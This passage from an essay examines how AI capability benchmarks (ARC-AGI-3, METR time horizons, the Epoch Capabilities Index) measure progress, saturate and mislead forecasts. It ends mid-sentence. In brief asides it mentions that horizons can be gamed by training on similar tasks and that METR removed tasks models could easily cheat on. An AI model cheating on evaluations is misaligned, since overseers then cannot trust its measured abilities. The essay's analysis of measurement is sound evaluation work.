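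When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.51%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the test's creators saw the low scores as a sign of how far AI remained from human adaptability. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models, and scores began to rise in July.

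| Date (2026) | Best score, Standard harness | Best score, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.51% | – |
| 9 July | 7.78% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | – |
| 24 July | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | – |
| September | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| November | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

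This setup caused some of the low early scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. It solved all six levels of one game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind but not harnesses built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

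A harness of the second sort produced even higher scores in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games. The procedure was generous because it reran any game with a score below 80 using the stronger model and kept the better result, and the private games may be harder. But the models themselves had not changed, so much of their apparent lack of ability in early July was due to the way testers ran them.

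The harness does not account for the whole rise, because scores under the Standard harness also rose from 0.51% to 81.2% in eight months. Anthropic did not explain the jump in Opus 5's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* lists targeted training data and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as plausible causes. If so, part of the gain would be specific to this kind of game.

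The top scores have now reached a measurement ceiling. The scale ends at human efficiency, so a model that needs half as many actions as a person scores the same as one that only matches people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The organisers had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

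### A ceiling for which methods?

Chollet was right that language models lacked something they needed for ARC-AGI. Models that answer without reasoning or adapting to the puzzle still scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The best AI scores jumped when developers built systems that reason or adapt to each puzzle. Akhtar and colleagues note that a stagnant benchmark can distinguish between models again after a shift such as the arrival of reasoning models.

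It was a mistake to infer from the flat scores that AI had made no progress, and ARC Prize's explanation of o3 suggests why. To solve a new puzzle, a system needs useful knowledge and a way to recombine it. Suppose each is rated from 0 to 1 and the chance of success is their product. With invented numbers, a model with knowledge of 0.2 and recombination of 0.05 scores 1%. Scaling that raises knowledge to 0.9 brings the score to only 4.5%. If a new technique then raises recombination to 0.85, the score rises to 76.5%, but the older model with the same technique would score only 17%. Years of scaling can therefore contribute a great deal to a jump while barely moving the score beforehand.

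The ARC-AGI results are compatible with Sutskever's claim in autumn 2024 that scaling up pre-training was yielding less. The broader claim that AI had hit a wall, also made that autumn, proved wrong within weeks.

A forecast of a capability ceiling therefore has to name the methods it covers. In 2020, "Models that answer directly will stay below 20% on ARC-AGI-1, however large they grow" would have been a useful, testable forecast. But a forecaster who can excuse every failure by pointing to a new method has the same problem as the athletics researchers who assumed "present conditions". A forecast about AI as a whole also has to include an estimate of how likely developers are to find another method, and how soon. Some forecasters do this by adding a second S-curve for reasoning. In 2024, the best evidence for that estimate came from small experiments with unusual methods, such as Greenblatt's,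 which the main record series left out.

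## METR time horizons: a scale without a maximum

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, MMLU and FrontierMath cannot exceed 100%. METR avoids that limit by scoring models in units of time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time has no maximum, so in principle the scale can register any amount of improvement. In 2026, METR's chart of horizons was central to a dispute over whether AI progress is exponential or has begun to level off.

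### From pass rates to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

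METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For tasks without usable timings it relied on estimates. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope can differ between models. When t equals h, p is 50%.

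The paper gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of 110 minutes. It also found that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizons. If the factor is five, β is 0.86, and the curve for o3 gives these chances:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |
| 30 hours | 8% |

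With β fixed, each doubling of h adds 0.6 to the logit of the success rate on every task. Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore equivalent to steady growth in ability on the logit scale, as in world A of the opening example.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI systems usually finish them much faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

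Time horizons are also based on how long tasks take a capable newcomer. When METR compared outside contractors with the maintainers of a piece of software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same few issues.

### A doubling every seven months

Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues found that they had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

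METR trusted this growth rate more than its horizon estimate for any single model. If the suite contains unusually easy hour-long tasks, every model's horizon is overestimated, but the growth from one model to the next changes much less. Extrapolating the rate gave an 80% chance that AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 pointed to 2027 or even late 2026.

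Kwa and colleagues also considered an S-curve, but wrote that as long as horizons showed no sign of levelling off, it was "essentially impossible to predict when or if" they would. METR gives the same reason on its website for not fitting one, since small changes in the data would produce very different asymptotes, as they did for marathon records.

### An S-curve through the same points

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models that had each been at the frontier, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection, or midpoint, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. They present this as contradicting METR, which they say had placed the inflection far in the future. But in its appendix on alternative curves, METR claimed only that nobody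 could predict the inflection.

Since data alone could not settle the matter, they also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. Their second model treats a system's horizon as a product of two technologies:

h(t) = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

The function b describes the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The function r describes trained reasoning and is zero for models without it. Both are S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

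Taking logarithms turns the product of the technologies' contributions into a sum. Each technology's term rises steadily until its inflection point and barely grows afterwards, so a series of staggered S-curves can look like one long exponential. Ge and colleagues prove that growth slows as each component matures and stops after the last. On this view, extrapolating METR's trend assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving soon enough to sustain it.

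They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between a curve and METR's horizons. The last column below shows the square root of that error, which is a typical gap in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Product of two S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Product of two splines (flexible curves) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
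| Product of two exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

This table is a poor guide to which curve is right. The product of two S-curves becomes a single S-curve when γ₂ is zero, so it could have fitted at least as well as the single curve. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on the tasks, while they fitted the single S-curve directly to the quantity scored in the table. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that every curve is judged on the data used to fit it, and that their product has more parameters than METR's exponential.

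They aimed to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth" rather than make a forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, also has a stronger title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

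### The ceiling implied by the inflection

Ge and colleagues did not state where the single S-curve levels off, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which this curve reaches on 6 June 2025. METR's figures were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. A curve that passes between them levels off at around 190 to 220 minutes, or between three and four hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, would already have been most of the way to that ceiling.

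| Date of measurement | Model | Task suite | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original | 2.9 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4.8 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Time Horizon 1.1 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | New, harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

METR published its figure for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on the preprint, using the same suite as for the other 15 figures. The 95% interval began at 110 minutes, so this figure alone did not refute a ceiling of about 200 minutes, but the later measurements did. The suites differ, so the exact ratios are unreliable. However, METR's change of suite in January 2026 raised its estimate for GPT-5 by only 55%, whereas 27 hours is about eight times the implied ceiling.

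METR's original trend was also too slow. Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes would have given about 13 hours by November 2026. That was too low by a factor of about two, compared with a factor of eight for the S-curve.

The two-technology model is harder to judge because its reasoning component had only just passed its inflection point. From June 2026 neither component can more than double, so the model allows at most two further doublings of the horizon, which would take about seven months at the pace METR reported in November. But the horizons it predicted were already too low. The model stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and extending the trend of doubling every seven months from the horizons of late 2025 gives only six to eight hours by then.

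### Squared minutes and squared doublings

Whether an exponential or an S-curve fits better depends almost entirely on the choice between raw time and log time. The table below compares an exponential that doubles every 196 days from GPT-2's two seconds with an S-curve similar to the one Ge and colleagues fitted. The S-curve has a ceiling of 210 minutes, an inflection on 6 June 2025 and a growth rate of 3.1 per year.

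| Model | Measured | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 0.00004 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5.4 minutes | 12 seconds | 6.5 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 83 minutes | 96 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 173 minutes | 169 minutes | 207 minutes |

Measured in minutes, the S-curve's squared errors add up to about 175 and the exponential's to about 1,160, nearly all of it from the last model. The S-curve is off by a factor of 50,000 on GPT-2, but this adds almost nothing to its total because GPT-2's time horizon is only two seconds. Measured in doublings, the squared errors add up to about 270 for the S-curve and 0.13 for the exponential.

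Log time suits these data better because measurement errors grow in proportion to the estimates. METR's 95% interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Minimizing squared error in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the least certain points. A typical error of five minutes also looks less impressive given that METR's revision of its tasks moved GPT-5's estimate by 76 minutes, from 138 to 214.

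The one argument for fitting in raw time is that squared errors in minutes give recent models more weight than GPT-2, if crudely, and someone worried that the process has changed should want that. Fitting in log time does not rule out a plateau either. A curve that bends over in log time could match every early model and still level off, and with 15 data points the plateau could be almost anywhere.

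### Can the data separate the shapes?

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's task results that same month with a Bayesian model of ability and difficulty. Four paths for ability over time fitted equally well: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that saturates. Their forecasts differed widely. The straight line forecast a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, and the quadratic between July 2028 and March 2032. Moss's result supports the modest version of Ge and colleagues' claim, that METR's data in early 2026 could not exclude a plateau, but it undermines their S-curve as much as METR's exponential.

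Epoch AI compared several measures of capability, including METR's horizons, and found a clear speed-up since 2024 that seemed to coincide with reasoning models. It warned that the speed-up might be smaller on tasks whose results are hard to check. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* objects to the common slogan that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. The slogan is true, but without a date for the bend it can't be used to predict next year's progress.

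A statistical study from October suggests that the horizon itself may bend for reasons unrelated to AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Their simpler model replaces that logarithm with a flexible curve f, estimated from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

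The horizon is the time at which f equals α/β, where α is the system's ability. They found that f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes far less improvement in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

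Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's estimates have grown exponentially so far. When they plotted the abilities α directly, suitably rescaled, the result almost matched METR's chart. But nobody knows what f looks like beyond the longest tasks. Suppose, as an invented example, that ability rises by one unit a year, and that each doubling of task length requires one more unit of ability up to 16 hours and three more units after that. A model with a four-hour horizon today reaches 8 hours after one year and 16 after two, but doesn't reach 32 until the fifth year. Progress would seem to slow on the chart even though ability had grown at a constant rate. A flat stretch of f would instead make steady growth look like a sudden leap.

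### A ceiling made of tasks

METR fits a curve to a model's success rate against task length and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's time horizon. The scale has no maximum, but once a model passes more than half of even the longest tasks in the suite, the crossing lies beyond the data and METR has to extrapolate.

Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks and, for simplicity, that these alone determine the horizon. With β at 0.86, as above, the estimated horizon varies with the number of tasks solved, as follows.

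| Solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 26 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 43 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 80 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 205 hours |
| 10 of 10 | no finite estimate |

Near the top, one extra success at least doubles the estimate. In a real suite, shorter tasks make the curve more stable, but the problem remains. The LessWrong contributor shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then mattered most for leading models. One or two lucky successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon, and so would training on similar problems.

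Repeated runs of the same task add little precision to a time horizon estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system tried the same task several times, all its attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Precision therefore depends mostly on how many different tasks there are at the right length.

METR estimates its error bars by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly refitting the curve to random samples of its tasks and attempts. When few tasks are too hard for a model, some samples leave out most of them, and the estimate rises sharply. As a model nears the limit of a suite, the upper end of its interval should therefore rise first, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The horizons below, in minutes with 95% intervals, come from METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks.

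| Model | Original suite | Upper end ÷ estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 1.9 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 1.7 | 60 (32–106) | 1.8 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 1.8 | 121 (74–201) | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 2.0 | 214 (117–480) | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 4.4 | 320 (170–729) | 2.3 |

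A METR note from the same month puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and says the error was larger for models like Opus 4.5 because the benchmark was beginning to saturate. Its author had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Time Horizon 1.1 narrowed the interval by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this was enough for only a few months. On 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite.

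*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique on LessWrong, overstates the problem when it says that the intervals are too wide to separate even models of obviously different ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the models attempt the same tasks and so share much of the error, and METR notes that comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The criticism does hold for changes over a few months.

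Faulty tasks, like faulty answer keys, can cap the horizon. If three of the ten tasks in the example reject every correct solution, even a perfect model solves only seven and gets a horizon of 43 hours. If five are faulty, it gets 16 hours. Horizons near the limit of a suite can therefore grow without bound if the hardest tasks are sound, or level off if they are faulty. When METR updated its suite, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat.

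### Why longer tasks are hard to add

METR acknowledged in its February 2026 progress report that most of the tasks used to calculate the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that it would have to build longer ones. To measure the length of a longer task reliably, skilled people have to spend days on it, usually more than once. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used estimates for the rest.

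In the original study, people succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts at many of the longer tasks, and METR estimated task length from the successful attempts only. Kwa and colleagues thought this made the tasks look shorter than they were and so understated the models' horizons.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much these problems matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

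On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, roughly half the original seven. The paper's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

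The new report also includes open-ended tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can most easily train models by reward on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, so a scale built on checkable tasks probably measures the abilities that are improving fastest.

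The time horizon can therefore overstate progress in work as a whole, while the limits of the task suite hide progress in coding. METR had already found that models did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the complete result instead of running automatic tests. However, the first study found no sign that progress on messier tasks was levelling off.

### Comparing horizons from different suites

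An hour on one suite may not match an hour on another, even when the same organisation builds both. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, horizons grew 16-fold on METR's original suite and 59-fold on Time Horizon 1.1. Dividing GPT-5's horizon on the new suite by GPT-4's on the old one gives 25-fold, which matches neither suite. The increase from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 to the 27 hours of November 2026 therefore may not mean that horizons slightly more than doubled in those nine months.

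The estimated speed of progress also depends on the task suite. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the new one. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months may therefore partly reflect the change in tasks and partly the period covered, since growth from 2024 onward was faster on both suites.

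The usual remedy is to run some of the same models on both suites and work out a conversion from their results. METR's comparison with SWE-bench Verified shows that a single shared model is not enough. Kwa and colleagues could also calculate horizons from SWE-bench Verified because human annotators had estimated how long each task would take.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
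|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

Claude 3 Opus has a time horizon nearly eight times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Applying that ratio to o1's 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified would give a horizon of more than six hours on METR's tasks, but METR measured 39 minutes. Horizons also doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's tasks. One likely reason for these differences is that SWE-bench Verified's annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. When METR timed its own contractors on four tasks labelled as fixes of under 15 minutes, they averaged 33 minutes.

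Differences between fields are larger still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. Nguyen and Fithian note that for video understanding, METR found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds. Where that link is weak, a horizon in hours has little meaning, and forecasters need a scale based on difficulty inferred from the models' own results.

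## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many tests on one scale

Schools have the same trouble with exams that METR has with task suites. Pupils sit different papers in different years, and 70% on an easy paper may show less ability than 60% on a hard one. Exam designers deal with this through *item response theory*, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of models that relate unobservable traits, such as ability, to observable responses. Epoch AI uses the theory to combine AI benchmarks (41 as of June 2026) into one *latent ability scale*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

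### Ability, difficulty and slope

In this theory each AI model has an ability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the test is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, so each extra point of ability adds α to the logit of the score. METR's curve for time horizons has the same form, but METR gets a task's difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

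Epoch AI explains the slope with two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4 points on the index. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, has a shallow slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| Ability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

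The slope depends partly on how the test's writers choose their questions. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* considers a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test measures ability precisely, but only within a narrow range. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wider range but has fewer questions at each level, so its scores are noisier.

### Three tests and four models

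In this invented example, every test has a slope of 1.

| Model | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Middle test (difficulty 4) | Hard test (difficulty 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| X | 3 | 95% | 27% | 1% |
| Y | 6 | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| Z | 8 | 100% | 98% | 50% |

Models Y and Z tie on the easy test, so a chart of its scores would show no progress between them. On the hard test, Z scores four times as much as Y. But the hard test is useless for comparing W with X, even though they are three units apart.

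Testers seldom run every model on every test. Suppose they ran W only on the easy test, X on the easy and middle tests, Y on the middle and hard tests, and Z only on the hard test. W and Z have no test in common, but we can still estimate the gap between them by adding up the gaps between models that do. On the easy test, X scored 95% and W scored 50%. The logits of those scores differ by 2.9, so X is 2.9 units above W. On the middle test, Y is 3.0 above X, and on the hard test, Z is 2.0 above Y. The total is 7.9, close to the true gap of 8.

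Models X and Y connect the tests in this chain. If nobody had run X on the middle test, no result would link W to Z, and the gap between them could be any size. Real tests also have different slopes, so a new test has two unknowns, D and α. Placing it on the scale requires scores from at least two models of known ability, and both scores must be well away from 0% and 100%.

In Epoch AI's data, a model with one ability estimate has very different scores on two tests. *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, with an ability of 142. The model scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath.

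### Fitting 1,324 scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) published the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The fit did not use release dates or computing power, so it did not require ability to rise over time.

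The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling both while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

The best models' ability had risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (95% interval for the yearly rise: 0.45 to 0.67). Ability also tracked METR's time horizons closely (R² = 0.85). By the formula Ho and colleagues fitted, a rise of 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months.

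They also ran a back-test, extending the trend in a straight line using only models released before September 2024. They chose that date as the hardest for their method, because OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared that month and every later record-holder was a reasoning model. Over the following year, the best models did slightly better than the line. An extrapolation of the ARC-AGI-1 record from the same period would have been wrong by more than a decade. The index did better partly because it averages over many tests, so a new technique that transforms results on one test moves the total much less.

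### The record of November 2026

Epoch AI rescales the index for publication so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A difference of 0.55 in the original units equals between 13 and 16 points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. A trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have reached only about 168 by November 2026, so the newest models are several months ahead of it.

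A rise from 169 to 174 on the index would barely change scores on most older tests. By the formula, it would raise a WeirdML score from 87% to 91% and an ARC-AGI score from 99.3% to 99.8%. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI but with a difficulty of 171.5, it would raise the score from 37% to 63%.

Epoch AI's estimate of the trend has changed. On 30 November, Ivanov cited it as 16.6 points a year in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Stronger AI models may account for the difference, but Epoch AI also changed its method in between. Since a report of 4 November, it has used a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability. In any case, Epoch AI refits all the AI models together whenever results arrive, so a model's index can change even if nobody has tested it again.

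### One number for many skills

A single scale works only if a model that is better at one thing is usually better at others. So far this has mostly been true. Krakauer found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Among 19 models that had taken the same five tests, one common factor explained 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60% in human intelligence testing.

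That comparison overstates how closely the AI models' skills are related. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which produces high correlations even between unrelated skills. Two human skills that both improve with age would look just as closely related in a sample ranging from toddlers to adults.

Models of the same generation differ in their strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models read images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, ability still accounted for 81% of the variation.

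The index can mislead forecasters by hiding a ceiling in one skill. Suppose half the tests measure programming and half measure vision, and all are equally informative. If programming ability rises by 10 points and vision ability stays the same, the index rises by about 5. A forecaster who saw only the index would expect slow gains in both. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are more specific but draw on fewer tests.

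### Faulty keys at the top of the curve

The formula assumes that the maximum score on every test is 100%, which is false if the answer key has errors. In this invented example, a test has a difficulty of 150, a slope of 0.2, and errors in 10% of its answer key. The last column gives the ability that the formula implies if nobody knows about the errors.

| True ability | Score with a sound key | Score with the faulty key | Ability implied |
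|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 45% | 149 |
| 160 | 88% | 79% | 157 |
| 170 | 98% | 88% | 160 |
| 180 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 161 |
| 190 | 100% | 90% | 161 |

On this test alone, every model above 170 seems to have the same ability. Harder, sound tests will show differences between those models, and the fit can reconcile the results by giving the faulty test a shallower slope. A straight line through the logits of the faulty scores at 150 and 180 has a slope of 0.08, less than half the true slope. Tests with shallow slopes get less weight, which limits the error in the overall index, but the wrong slope still distorts the estimates for weaker models, whose scores on this test were informative.

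The Bayesian version of the index may be more sensitive to such errors than the original. It assumes that scores become less noisy as they approach 100%. If the usual miss on a test is 10 points for a model that should score 50%, it is only 2 points for a model that should score 99%. If the second model scores 90%, its nine-point miss is four and a half times the usual size, and the fit has to change the slope or the model's estimated ability considerably. The 2025 method gave a nine-point miss the same weight anywhere on the curve.

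Epoch AI could correct the scores before fitting the index only if it had already audited every answer key. The 2025 fit included FrontierMath, whose audit came months later.

### Running out of tests

Keeping old, saturated tests in the index does no harm. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K stay in so that the series can include earlier models. The index still needs unsaturated tests at the top end, because the precision of each estimate depends on them.

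If a test has n questions and a model scores p, sampling error in the model's ability is roughly

1 / (α·√(n·p(1 − p)))

For a test with 500 questions and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, this gives:

| Score | Error in ability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 points |
| 90% | 0.7 points |
| 99% | 2.1 points |
| 99.8% | 4.8 points |

At 99.8%, the error is as large as the gap between the last two records. If a model got a perfect score on every test, only Epoch AI's prior assumptions would put an upper limit on its estimated ability, just as a model that solved all of METR's tasks would have no finite time horizon.

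Epoch AI's rules would stop the series before that happened. A model gets an index value only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that makes scores comparable across tests. If a future model scores above 90% on all but three of its tests, it will get no index value. A gap in the chart is better than a false plateau because readers can't mistake it for a lack of progress.

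Very hard tests don't help either until models begin to pass them. GPT-6 Astra scored 2 out of 68 (3%) on FrontierMath Erdős, which is too low to count towards the four. Ho and colleagues add that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because nearly all the scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests that most people may underestimate how soon tests will stop being able to set an upper limit on AI abilities. AI companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its abilities fall short of some dangerous level, but a saturated test can only show a minimum level of ability. The essay's suggestions include testing models on unsolved problems.

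### What a point is worth

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The strongest objection comes from a 2026 essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, which argues that the equal spacing results from the choice of formula. Epoch AI chose the logistic curve by convention, and other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

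A change of units makes the same point. Define a new quantity B = e^C and write the formula as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(ln B − D)))

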